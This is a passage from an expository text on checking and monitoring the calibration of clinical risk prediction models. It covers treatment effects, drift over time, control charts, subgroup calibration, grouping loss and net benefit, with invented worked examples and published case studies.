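The easiest remedy is to state which treatment policy the predicted risk refers to, such as "risk if the patient takes no statins for ten years" or "risk under usual care in 2015". The plot's caption should also give the share of patients in each group who started treatment during follow-up. Reporting this share requires treatment records from before and after the prediction, and it explains a gap between predicted and observed risk without correcting it. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI doesn't require authors to report how a model's predictions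 and the treatments that follow might affect the model's performance.

Counterfactual validation goes further and estimates what the event rate would have been under the stated policy. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted untreated risk of 40%. Half of them had low blood pressure at the time of the prediction and a true untreated risk of 60%, and the other half had a risk of 20%. Doctors treated 450 of the first half and 300 of the second:

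| Patients | Untreated | Events among the untreated | Weight | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with low blood pressure | 50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 500 without | 200 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| All | 250 | 70 | | 400 |

Weighting each untreated patient to stand for all similar patients gives 400 events per 1,000, or 40%, which agrees with the prediction. The raw rate among the untreated is 70/250, or 28%, which would suggest that the model overpredicts. The weighted estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, as large as that of a simple count in about 170 patients, because the 50 untreated patients with low blood pressure provide three-quarters of the weighted events. If doctors had treated all 500 patients with low blood pressure, there would be no untreated patients to represent that group.

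The method also assumes that the records include every reason for treatment that is related to the outcome. If doctors treated some patients because they looked ill, and the records don't show this, the untreated patients are healthier than their weights imply and the estimate is too low. Models that predict risk under a chosen treatment need similar assumptions, or data from large randomised trials.

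A randomised comparison avoids this assumption. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign hospitals or wards to use the model or not, then compare patients' outcomes between the two arms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe to deploy. If the model also runs in the comparison arm with its predictions hidden from staff, data from that arm provide a calibration plot unaffected by treatment that the model triggered.

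Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive, hard to organise and sometimes unethical, and that a model may be out of date by the time one finishes. Hiding predictions is especially hard to defend when an effective treatment exists and the model has identified someone who probably needs it. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction costs much less, but it can't separate the model's effect from everything else that changed over the same period.

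## Repeating the check over calendar time

A calibration plot averages over the whole period in which its patients arrived. In another invented example, 5,000 patients arrive over ten months, and a model expects 150 events in each half of that period. The actual counts are 180 in the first half and 120 in the second, which add up to the expected 300. If the error within each half is the same proportion at every level of risk, all ten pooled points lie on the diagonal. But the model predicted too few events in the first half, with an O:E ratio of 1.2, and too many in the second, with a ratio of 0.8. In the top decile group, with an average prediction of 25%, 30% of patients had the event in the first half and 20% in the second.

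Errors in opposite directions cancel across time, as they do within a wide risk group. Separate plots for the two halves would show these errors. The two O:E ratios differ by about 3.5 standard errors on the log scale, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Doctors who use the model next month need to know about the second half, because if the recent event rate continues, the predicted risks will be 25% too high. Pooling can also make a recent error look smaller than it is. In the invented table from earlier sections, the model predicted 300 events and 240 occurred. Those 240 could be 120 in each half, or 150 followed by 90. In the second case, multiplying every predicted risk by 0.8 would still leave the model predicting a third more events than were now occurring (120 against 90).

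### Evidence that calibration drifts

The best-known example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the O:E ratio fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. If the change was steady, a single plot for the whole decade would have shown a ratio of about 0.5, which was accurate only around the middle of the period.

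The same article covers models of kidney injury in patients at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, built on admissions from 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, that fall alone would have produced an O:E ratio of 0.81, about the same as the invented model's. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven modelling methods on Veterans Affairs data for kidney injury and for death within 30 days of admission. All seven lost calibration but kept their discrimination, and random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regression models.

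Smaller changes can be harder to see in a summary number. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals, with a calibration curve for each year drawn from equal-count groups. The AUCs did not differ significantly between years. At one hospital, the sepsis and delirium curves moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, while the kidney injury curves stayed close to it. The ECE did not clearly rise, which is unsurprising because only about 2% of patients at that hospital had either sepsis or delirium, and the ECE mostly reflects the many patients at low risk.

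Kidney injury was much more common, so the difference could have come from sample size. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues checked this by reducing the sample size and, separately, the event rate in the kidney injury data. Neither change made the curves shift.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a 2016 model of severe tooth loss through successive rounds of a US health survey. The model drifted in a similar way to EuroSCORE. Its O:E ratio fell from 1.01 in 2016 to 0.79 in 2024, while its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. In a different US survey, the unchanged model had a ratio of 1.35, so switching surveys caused a larger error than eight years of drift, and in the opposite direction.

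Calibration can also be poor without drifting. EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE partly because the original had drifted. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested EuroSCORE II on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. It overpredicted from the start, with quarterly O:E ratios between 0.50 and 0.95, but its performance did not change substantially over the seven years, even though the patient mix did, with planned operations falling from 75% to 54% of the total.

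Discrimination sometimes deteriorates before calibration. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracks four AI systems in routine use at one large health organisation over 18 to 24 months. In a system that predicts transfer to intensive care, the calibration slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards, while the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. In a system based on scans, the AUC dropped first, from 0.86 to 0.83, while the interval for the slope (0.88 to 1.02) still included 1. The intensive care system made about 12 predictions per patient, so the intervals around its results are probably too narrow unless the resampling kept each patient's predictions together.

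### How long each window should be

Splitting the data by date reveals drift but leaves fewer events in each plot. Suppose the 5,000 patients in the original invented table arrived over ten months, 500 a month, and the model overpredicted steadily. Each month it expected 30 events and 24 occurred. The standard deviation of a month's count is about 5.1, so

z = (24 − 30) / 5.1 ≈ −1.2,

which is well within the range of chance. A test at the 5% level would detect an error of this size in only about one month in five. The ten months together give z = −3.7.

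The monthly decile plots would be even less informative. Each group would have 50 patients, and expected events would average three per group, ranging from 0.25 in the lowest to 12.5 in the highest. The five lowest groups together would have four expected events. A reader of the ten plots would see points scattered on both sides of the diagonal and could easily miss an error that the pooled plot shows clearly.

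The table gives the trade-off for this model, assuming that it expects 30 events a month:

| Window | Expected events | In the lowest decile group | In the highest decile group | Usual range of O:E for a calibrated model | Average age of the data when the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.71 to 1.41 | 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 90 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 6 weeks |
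| 6 months | 180 | 1.5 | 75 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 3 months |
| 12 months | 360 | 3 | 150 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 6 months |
| 24 months | 720 | 6 | 300 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 1 year |

A 24-month window measures the O:E ratio precisely, but if calibration is changing steadily, it describes the model as it was a year earlier.

Van Dijk and colleagues chose three-month windows so that each would contain at least 100 deaths, and used 12-month windows to analyse types of operation separately. The three-month windows averaged 103 deaths, so some must have had fewer than 100. A window of average size with the lowest observed mortality, 1.9%, would have had about 70. With about 100 deaths per quarter and an average O:E ratio of about 0.74, chance alone would spread the 28 quarterly ratios from about 0.6 to 0.9, so most of the movement between quarters could be noise.

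The same trade-off applies when researchers choose how much recent data to use for updating a model. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with covid-19, used the most recent 2,000 patients, a number based partly on sample size formulas. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than other strategies and was the least sensitive to the length of the window. In simulations with a constant event rate, however, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models had calibration intercepts and slopes further from their ideal values than a model that was not updated.

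A sensible report combines a quarterly time series of the O:E ratio, calibration intercept and slope, with confidence intervals, and a decile plot pooled over a longer window, such as a year, to show where on the risk scale the error lies. The O:E ratio and intercept usually become stable with less data than the slope. In the invented data, the slope's 95% interval is 0.82 to 1.08 with all ten months, but would be roughly 0.5 to 1.4 with one month. Calibration drift is also often a change in the overall level. When *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a falling event rate, the intercept of the model without updates moved further from zero in each period, while the slope stayed within 0.02 of 1.

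### Fixed or recomputed deciles

An analyst who draws a new plot each year can recompute the decile edges from that year's patients or keep the first year's edges. Recomputing can hide a change in the patients and can also produce false drift.

Suppose a model is accurate for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, but only 30% of those with a predicted risk of 40% have the event. In the first year, the top decile group contains 800 patients at 20% and 200 at 40%, so its average prediction is 24% and its observed rate is 22%. In the second year the hospital treats sicker patients, and the group contains 200 patients at 20% and 800 at 40%. The average prediction is now 36% and the observed rate is 28%. The O:E ratio has fallen from 0.92 to 0.78, although the model is as accurate at each predicted risk as before.

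With a fixed edge at 30%, the group above the edge would have a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 30% in both years. The real change would be its growth from 200 patients to 800. Recomputed groups always contain a tenth of the patients each, so their counts don't show this growth.

Fixed edges are better for comparing periods, but the groups become unequal in size as the patients change, and some may have too few events to interpret. Analysts can merge those groups under the same rule in every period. If they prefer recomputed deciles, they should print the edges and a histogram of predicted risks for each period.

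### Repeated tests and control charts

A monthly test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one month out of 20 on average. Over two years, the probability of at least one false alarm for a perfectly calibrated model is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71.

Testing each month at the 0.2% level keeps the two-year risk of a false alarm to about 5%. But in the invented example, an alarm would then require 14 or fewer events in a month, or 46 or more. A model that steadily overpredicted, with 24 events a month, would almost never trigger one.

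Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each month separately, keeps the earlier evidence. Successive tests share data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. With ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level, a calibrated model has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 40% if the tests were independent. Testing at about the 1% level each time reduces the 19% chance to 5%.

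A control chart accumulates evidence in a more targeted way. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. It compares the hypothesis that the model is calibrated with a particular kind of miscalibration chosen in advance, for example that every patient's true odds are δ times the predicted odds. Each patient with predicted risk p and outcome y (1 for an event, 0 for none) contributes the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is under the second hypothesis:

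score = y × ln(δ) − ln(1 − p + δp).

The chart adds up the scores and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. It signals an alarm when the total crosses a control limit.

For the invented model, a natural choice is δ = 0.75, meaning the true odds are a quarter lower than predicted. A patient with a predicted risk of 25% then adds 0.065 without an event and subtracts 0.22 with one. A month with 24 events adds about 0.73 to the total, and a month with the expected 30 subtracts about 0.99. If the analyst updates the chart once a month and sets the limit at 4.8, the average time to a false alarm for a calibrated model is at least e^4.8 ≈ 120 months. With 24 events every month, the total reaches 5.1 in the seventh month, which passes the limit and triggers an alarm.

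The chart needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can use it for a commercial model whose formula is secret. Franck and colleagues also let the alternative hypothesis include a change in the calibration slope, and recalculate the control limits as new predictions arrive. They tested the chart on simulated data and an image classifier, but not on hospital data.

Franck and colleagues' chart generalises one that Steiner and colleagues designed in 2000 to monitor surgical results. The surgical chart uses a risk model to account for how sick the patients are, and an alarm suggests that the surgeons' results have changed. Franck and colleagues use the same arithmetic to check the model. An alarm alone could mean either that the surgeons' results have changed or that the model is miscalibrated.

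Another group of methods lets an analyst check any number of times without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. They rely on an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the model is calibrated. The likelihood ratio behind the CUSUM score is an e-value. In the invented example, each month with 24 events multiplies the evidence against calibration by e^0.73 ≈ 2.1, so the running product is about 19 after four such months and 39 after five. For a calibrated model, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many months the analyst watches.

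The running product never resets, so a long period of good calibration delays detection of later miscalibration. After a year with exactly 30 events a month, the hypothetical model would have to overpredict for about 21 months before the product reached 20. *Which Loans, Not How Many* therefore includes restarts in its method for models already in use.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also separates changes in the calibration slope from changes in the overall level. It takes the number of events each month as given and uses only which cases had them. Suppose two patients have predicted risks of 25% and 1%, and exactly one has an event. Their odds are 1/3 and 1/99, so the first patient is 33 times as likely to be the one affected, a probability of 97%. Halving both patients' odds doesn't change this. If the true calibration slope were 0.63, the probability would be about 90%. This evidence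 accumulates only when the model's ranking or spread is wrong, so a general fall in the event rate doesn't trigger an alarm.

### Dynamic calibration curves

A dynamic calibration curve changes slightly after every patient, so it doesn't require dividing the calendar into windows. It starts as the regression line that gives the calibration slope, with constant c and slope b. If a patient's predicted log-odds are L and the current curve gives a risk of ĝ, the simplest rule adds η × (y − ĝ) to c and η × (y − ĝ) × L to b, where η is a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, a patient with ĝ = 25% lowers c by 0.0025 if they don't have the event and raises it by 0.0075 if they do. If a quarter of such patients have the event, these changes cancel and the curve stays in place.

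Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, combine these curves with a drift detector called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing. The steps are as follows:

1. For each patient, calculate the gap between the predicted risk and the current curve.
2. Keep a window of recent gaps, and compare the older part of it with the newer part.
3. If the newer gaps are larger by more than chance would explain, raise an alarm and drop the older part.
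4. Use the patients who remain in the window to update the model, choosing the smallest update that helps.

The window grows while calibration is stable and shrinks when it worsens, so the analyst doesn't have to fix its length. But the analyst still has to decide how much recent patients should influence the calibration curve. A large step size makes the curve follow recent patients closely, including their noise, while a small one makes it slow to respond. Davis and colleagues use an algorithm called Adam to adjust the step size.

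The system was applied to models of death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, which were built on Veterans Affairs operations from 2013 and run on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. It updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. It kept calibration stable for mortality and pneumonia, and restored the readmission model's calibration to its original level or better. But all three models had an update in 2014, so some updates may have corrected errors present from the start. The pneumonia model already had an O:E ratio of 0.92 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.99) in the 2013 test data.

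### Drift that differs between groups of patients

A plot for all patients can look stable while calibration worsens in one group. Davis and colleagues checked their surgical models every quarter by sex and by race. The pneumonia model's ICI worsened in men but not in women, which narrowed the calibration gap between the sexes. Updating the model on all patients together improved calibration more for men, who made up over 90% of the cases, so the gap in later years was larger than it would have been without the updates. Calibration differences between Black and white patients were generally stable, but increased in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

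Small numbers limit what such comparisons can show. The data contain about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. About 1% of all patients died within 30 days, and the rate was lower among women, so fewer than 37 women died per quarter. With so few deaths, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an O:E ratio anywhere from 0.73 to 1.38 for women. Noise also tends to raise the ICI in smaller groups. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, which would reduce this noise, so an apparent improvement for women relative to men could partly reflect a larger sample. For other racial groups, the quarterly samples were too small for any comparison.

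Longer windows would help for the smaller groups, with the O:E ratio as the main measure because it needs the fewest events. Analysts can also show the larger group over the same period.

### Waiting for outcomes

All these methods need outcomes, which take years to arrive for some models. In 2026, an analyst can fully check ten-year risk predictions only if they were made in 2016 or earlier. Suppose a heart-risk model was perfectly calibrated for people assessed in 2016, and event rates have fallen by 2% a year since then. The rate for people assessed today would be 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the prediction. The model would overpredict as badly as the one in the invented table, but the latest complete plot would still look perfect.

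*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports calibration plots for a cardiovascular risk model in British general practice, using 25 risk groups and Kaplan–Meier event rates. The model began to overpredict as the starting date for the predictions moved later, in line with the falling rate of cardiovascular disease, though the errors were not large. QRISK is now updated annually, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Annual updates let developers include more recent patients, but the follow-up of those patients is still incomplete.

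A model that also predicts one-year risk can be checked sooner, by comparing those predictions with the outcomes of patients assessed a year ago. Good calibration at one year doesn't guarantee good calibration at ten, but overprediction at one year is an early warning.

Even a short delay in learning outcomes can bias a plot. For a 30-day outcome, staff learn about an event on the day it happens, but they have to wait until day 30 to know that a patient has had no event. If an analyst includes every patient with a known outcome, recent patients with events enter the data before similar patients without them, and the observed rate is too high. The analyst should leave out everyone whose prediction is less than 30 days old, including those who have already had the event.

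In Kopanitsa's four systems, outcomes became available between 24 hours and eight weeks after the prediction, but missing inputs and late data were visible immediately. In the two systems that relied mainly on acute hospital records, a rising share of missing inputs was far more strongly associated with a falling calibration slope than changes in patient demographics were. With only four systems from one organisation, this is modest evidence that missing data cause miscalibration. But checking for missing inputs takes little effort, and a sudden rise in them needs investigation even if calibration has not yet worsened.

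*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration before outcomes are available, using a regression on summaries of new patients' data, such as the average predicted risk. The method can detect only changes that show up in those data. If a better drug halves the death rate among patients who otherwise look the same as before, the method cannot detect the change.

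### Finding the cause

If the change between two calibration plots is too large to be due to chance, the agreement between predicted and observed risk has changed. The plots do not show why. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for 1,000 patients in each of two years. In the first year, half of them have a symptom that the model does not use. The risk is 30% with the symptom and 10% without it, so 200 patients have the event and the model is well calibrated. In the second year, the observed rate is 15%.

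One possibility is that only a quarter of the second year's patients have the symptom, which gives 75 events among the 250 with it and 75 among the 750 without. Another is that the mix is unchanged and better care has cut every patient's risk by a quarter, which also gives 150 events. The plot would be the same in both cases. If the records include the symptom, an analyst can reweight the second year's patients to the original half-and-half mix. The event rate then returns to 20% if the mix had changed, but stays at 15% if care had improved.

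Other causes need other data:

| Possible cause | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Better or worse care for similar patients | Treatment records, and event rates over time among patients with the same characteristics |
| A different mix of patients | Recent patients weighted to match earlier ones |
| New equipment, forms or software | Dates of the changes, the share of missing values, and a sample of patients measured both ways |
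| A new way of recording the outcome | A sample of records from each period, reviewed under one definition |
| Different hospitals in the data | The same analysis in hospitals that contributed throughout |
| Treatment triggered by the model | Patients whose doctors did not see the predictions |

Several causes can operate at once. EuroSCORE's predictions rose as patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while deaths fell. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggestion that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. In one of the German hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, but the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the extra alerts to the growing number of observations in patients' records. They also suspect that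 the sepsis and delirium curves shifted because those diagnoses came from discharge codes, which change with coding policy, whereas the definition of kidney injury used a fixed set of laboratory-based criteria.

Errors in a few records can also look like drift. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated a correct model with data-entry errors, such as misplaced decimal points, in some patients' records. When ten records in 1,000 were wrong, a common test of fit raised a false alarm 63% of the time instead of 5%. The right fix in such cases is to clean the data rather than rebuild the model.

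The calibration slope gives a partial clue to why calibration has changed. A slope that stays near 1 while the intercept moves suggests a change in the overall level of risk, and a falling slope suggests that the predictors have lost some of their strength. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, applied this distinction to 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods, fitted a model on the earlier ones and tested it on the next. The slopes in the test periods were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period the intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted 44.4% mortality against an observed 40.5%. They concluded that the overall level of risk had drifted but the relative weights of the predictors had not.

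However, a slope near 1 shows only that the weighted combination of predictors still works. Individual weights can change in ways that offset each other. In a separate model fitted to all the data, 15 of 37 patient characteristics had associations with death that changed significantly over time. The recorded prevalence of high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, and its unadjusted association with death went from protective to slightly harmful. Liberski and colleagues attribute this reversal to changes in who received the diagnosis, because they think it implausible that the biology reversed.

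The number of units contributing to the registry also fell, from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last. When Liberski and colleagues adjusted for unit, 11 of the 22 associations that had changed significantly over time no longer showed a significant change. For those 11, the data can't separate a change in patients' risk from a change in which hospitals were reporting.

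## What a good calibration plot does not establish

Suppose all ten points on a model's calibration plot lie on the diagonal, the intervals are narrow, and the patients are recent and completely followed up. According to Van Calster and colleagues (2023), we can conclude only that the predicted risks were appropriate in the setting of the study that produced the plot. It does not follow that the model separates patients well, works equally well in men and women, or gives each patient the right risk, that using it improves decisions, or that it will work in another hospital.

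### Separating patients

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, calculate the error of a calibrated model that gives every patient the average event rate. Half the patients have a true risk of 90% and half a true risk of 10%, so the model predicts 50% for all of them. Its mean squared error (the Brier score) is 0.25. None of that comes from miscalibration, 0.16 comes from giving both groups the same prediction, and the remaining 0.09 comes from chance, which no model could remove. Recalibration can't reduce the 0.16, because it gives patients with the same prediction the same new prediction.

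The plot gives some information about discrimination, because the c-statistic of a calibrated model depends only on the distribution of its predicted risks. If the ten group averages in the invented table of 5,000 patients were all correct, they would imply a c-statistic of about 0.79. Ten points between 5% and 7% would imply a value not far above 0.5, even if they all lay on the diagonal.

### Subgroups that cancel out

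Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The true risk is 5% for the men and 15% for the women, so about 50 men and 150 women have the event. That is 10% of all 2,000 patients, so the point lies on the diagonal. But the O:E ratio is 0.5 in men and 1.5 in women, which the plot doesn't show. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk above 7.5%, they will treat all these men, though the men's true risk is below the threshold. With a threshold of 12%, they will treat none of the women, though the women's true risk is above it.

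If a logistic regression includes sex as a predictor, the fitting equations force the expected and observed numbers of events to agree within each sex in the data used to fit it. They do not force agreement among, say, women over 75, unless the model has a term for that group. Agreement within each sex is also not guaranteed in new patients.

The remedy is a separate plot or O:E ratio for each important group. Van Calster and colleagues drew separate plots by menopausal status for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and point out that the grouping variable need not be one of the model's predictors. The difficulty is sample size. A minority that makes up 5% of the invented patients, with average risks, would have 250 people and 15 expected events. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an O:E ratio between 0.6 and 1.6 in that group, so the data might not reveal an error as large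 as the one in women above. (Averages such as the ICI also run too high in small groups.)

Analysts can also search for miscalibrated subgroups that they did not specify in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes "unfairness trees", which split patients by their characteristics to find groups where calibration differs from the rest. In data from the GUSTO heart attack trial, several mortality models had broadly similar overall performance, but the trees showed meaningful differences in how their errors were distributed across subgroups. A search over many possible splits is likely to find some gaps by chance, so a subgroup found this way needs confirmation in patients not included in the search.

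### Individual risk and grouping loss

Even subgroup plots show averages. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group in which half the people could be certain to have cancer and the other half could have a 20% risk.

The machine-learning term for this error is grouping loss. When the measure of error is the Brier score, it is the variance of the true risks among patients with the same predicted risk, averaged over all patients. It is one of three parts of the total:

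Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

In the example of men and women, the Brier score of 0.09 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.0025 and an irreducible loss of 0.0875. The grouping loss is less than 3% of the total, even though the men's predictions are twice their true risk. When events are uncommon, a small grouping loss can therefore still matter a great deal to patients.

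The obstacle to measuring it is that nobody observes a true risk. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed an estimator that works around this:

1. Group patients by predicted risk, as for a calibration plot.
2. Within each group, use half the patients to grow a decision tree, which divides them by their characteristics into regions with different event rates.
3. Calculate the event rate of each region in the other half.
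4. Take the variance of these rates around the group's overall rate, giving larger regions more weight.
5. Subtract the variance that chance would produce, and the variance that arises because patients in one group have slightly different predicted risks.

The chance correction matters in small samples. With 50 men and 50 women instead of 1,000 of each, the uncorrected variance would average about 0.0034, compared with the true value of 0.0025.

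The result is only a lower bound, because patients within a region can still differ in risk. If the tree never splits on sex or anything related to it, the estimate in this example is zero. An upper bound is much harder to get. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates why with a forecaster who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or it may be one of two coins with opposite biases that the forecaster can't tell apart. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a more powerful reference model in place of the true risks, but then the accuracy of the estimate depends on that model.

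Tests for grouping loss have so far mostly used images and text. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers when the pictures were paintings, toys or tattoos, even after recalibration, but little or none on the standard test photographs. If the same pattern holds in medicine, grouping loss would be worst where a hospital's patients differ from those used to build the model, but these results don't show whether it does.

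A patient also has no single true risk to compare with the prediction, because the risk depends on which characteristics the model uses. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much one patient's predicted risk depends on choices that a calibration plot does not reveal. They trained models on the same six predictors to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients from Leuven. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining and completing the data, and three hospitals as alternative sources of training patients, which gave 594 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, for a total of 59,400 models.

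When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When the way the models were built varied too, the average span with 10,000 training patients was still 39 points, and one patient's span was 99 points. At a treatment threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side from the majority. Yet the models performed well overall, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93.

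The 39 points probably overstate how much two good models for Leuven would disagree, because two-thirds of the models were trained on patients in Rome or Malmö. Also, 37% of the tumours were malignant, and risks have less room to vary when the event is rare. But every model used the same six predictors, and changing those would have increased the spread. Barreñada and colleagues think better decisions on average are enough to justify using such a model, but that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with the patient.

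### Whether decisions improve

The usual measure of whether a model leads to better decisions is net benefit. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least t, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients, TP is the number of treated patients who have the event, and FP is the number of treated patients who don't. The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the choice of threshold. Treating at 10% implies that nine unnecessary treatments are an acceptable price for one necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts as a ninth of a necessary one. A model is worth using at that threshold only if its net benefit is higher than that of treating everybody and of treating nobody, which is always zero.

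Van Calster and colleagues apply this to the validation of ADNEX in 894 women. The model ranked the women well (a c-statistic of 0.91) but underpredicted their risk (an O:E ratio of 1.23), with almost the whole calibration curve above the diagonal. At the usual 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, the results were as follows (the net benefit of operating on everyone follows from the same counts):

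| Strategy | Women who would have extensive surgery | With cancer | Without cancer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX at 10% | 578 | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Everyone | 894 | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with operating extensively on everyone, using the model spares 296 women without cancer from extensive surgery but misses 20 women with cancer. At this threshold, sparing 296 women is worth as much as finding about 33 cancers, so the model's net benefit is equivalent to finding 13 more cancers per 894 women. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable, and ADNEX did better than both default strategies across that range despite underpredicting risk.

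Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* that a model beats treating nobody exactly when the event rate among patients above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everybody exactly when the rate among patients below it is lower than the threshold. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, the event rate was 72% (414/578) above the threshold and 6% (20/316) below it, so the model beat both. Underprediction put some women below the threshold who belonged above it, but not enough to raise the event rate in that group to 10%.

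Miscalibration near the threshold can make using a model worse than treating nobody or treating everybody. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients at a 10% threshold, with an average predicted risk of 12%, but only 14 of them (7%) have the event. The net benefit is 0.014 − 0.186/9 ≈ −0.007, so treating nobody would have been better. Now suppose a model places 400 of 1,000 patients below the same threshold, with an average predicted risk of 8%, but 56 of them (14%) have the event. Leaving these 400 untreated misses 56 events and spares 344 people unnecessary treatment, which is worth only 38 events (344/9). Treating everybody would have been better by the equivalent of 18 events per 1,000 patients.

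Calibration errors far from the decision threshold matter less. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested overpredicted above 20%, but was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where they expect the relevant thresholds to lie. At every threshold, its net benefit was higher than that of treating everybody, and it was positive at every threshold below 44%. Mishra and colleagues suggest estimating the net benefit lost to miscalibration with a graph that keeps the weight for unnecessary treatment fixed and plots the net benefit of every possible cut-off on the model's own scale. The estimated loss is the highest net benefit on the graph minus the net benefit at the intended threshold.

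A perfectly calibrated model avoids this kind of harm on average, but it may still add nothing. If all its predictions are between 1% and 4% and doctors treat at 10%, it never changes a decision. Grouping loss can also make a model much less useful than it could be. In the earlier example of men and women with a predicted risk of 10%, if the threshold is also 10%, treating all 2,000 has a net benefit of zero, the same as treating none, while treating only the women has a net benefit of 0.028. At a threshold of 20%, knowing their sex would make no difference, because doctors would treat neither group. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for a given amount of grouping loss, the possible harm to decisions is greatest where the calibrated risk equals the threshold. Its experiments used hate-speech detection, so the size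 of the effect in clinical models is unknown.

Net benefit is calculated from past data. It assumes that the threshold reflects the real benefits and harms of treatment and that doctors would follow the model, and it varies from sample to sample. Only a comparison of patients' outcomes with and without the model, preferably randomised, can confirm that using the model improves them.

### Other hospitals

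A model for death in hospital from covid-19 shows how far calibration can vary between places. Van Calster and colleagues describe its validation in 24 cohorts from 16 countries, with between 25 and 25,056 patients each. The results were:

| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

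A prediction interval gives the range to expect in a new hospital, whereas a confidence interval shows only how precisely we know the average. If the model's average predicted risk in a new hospital were 20%, the actual death rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 38%, so the pooled ratio of 0.65 is a poor guide to what any one hospital would find. The slope is more consistent across hospitals. Its whole interval is below 1, so the predictions are probably too extreme almost everywhere, and one correction to their spread might help most hospitals, but correcting the overall level requires local data.

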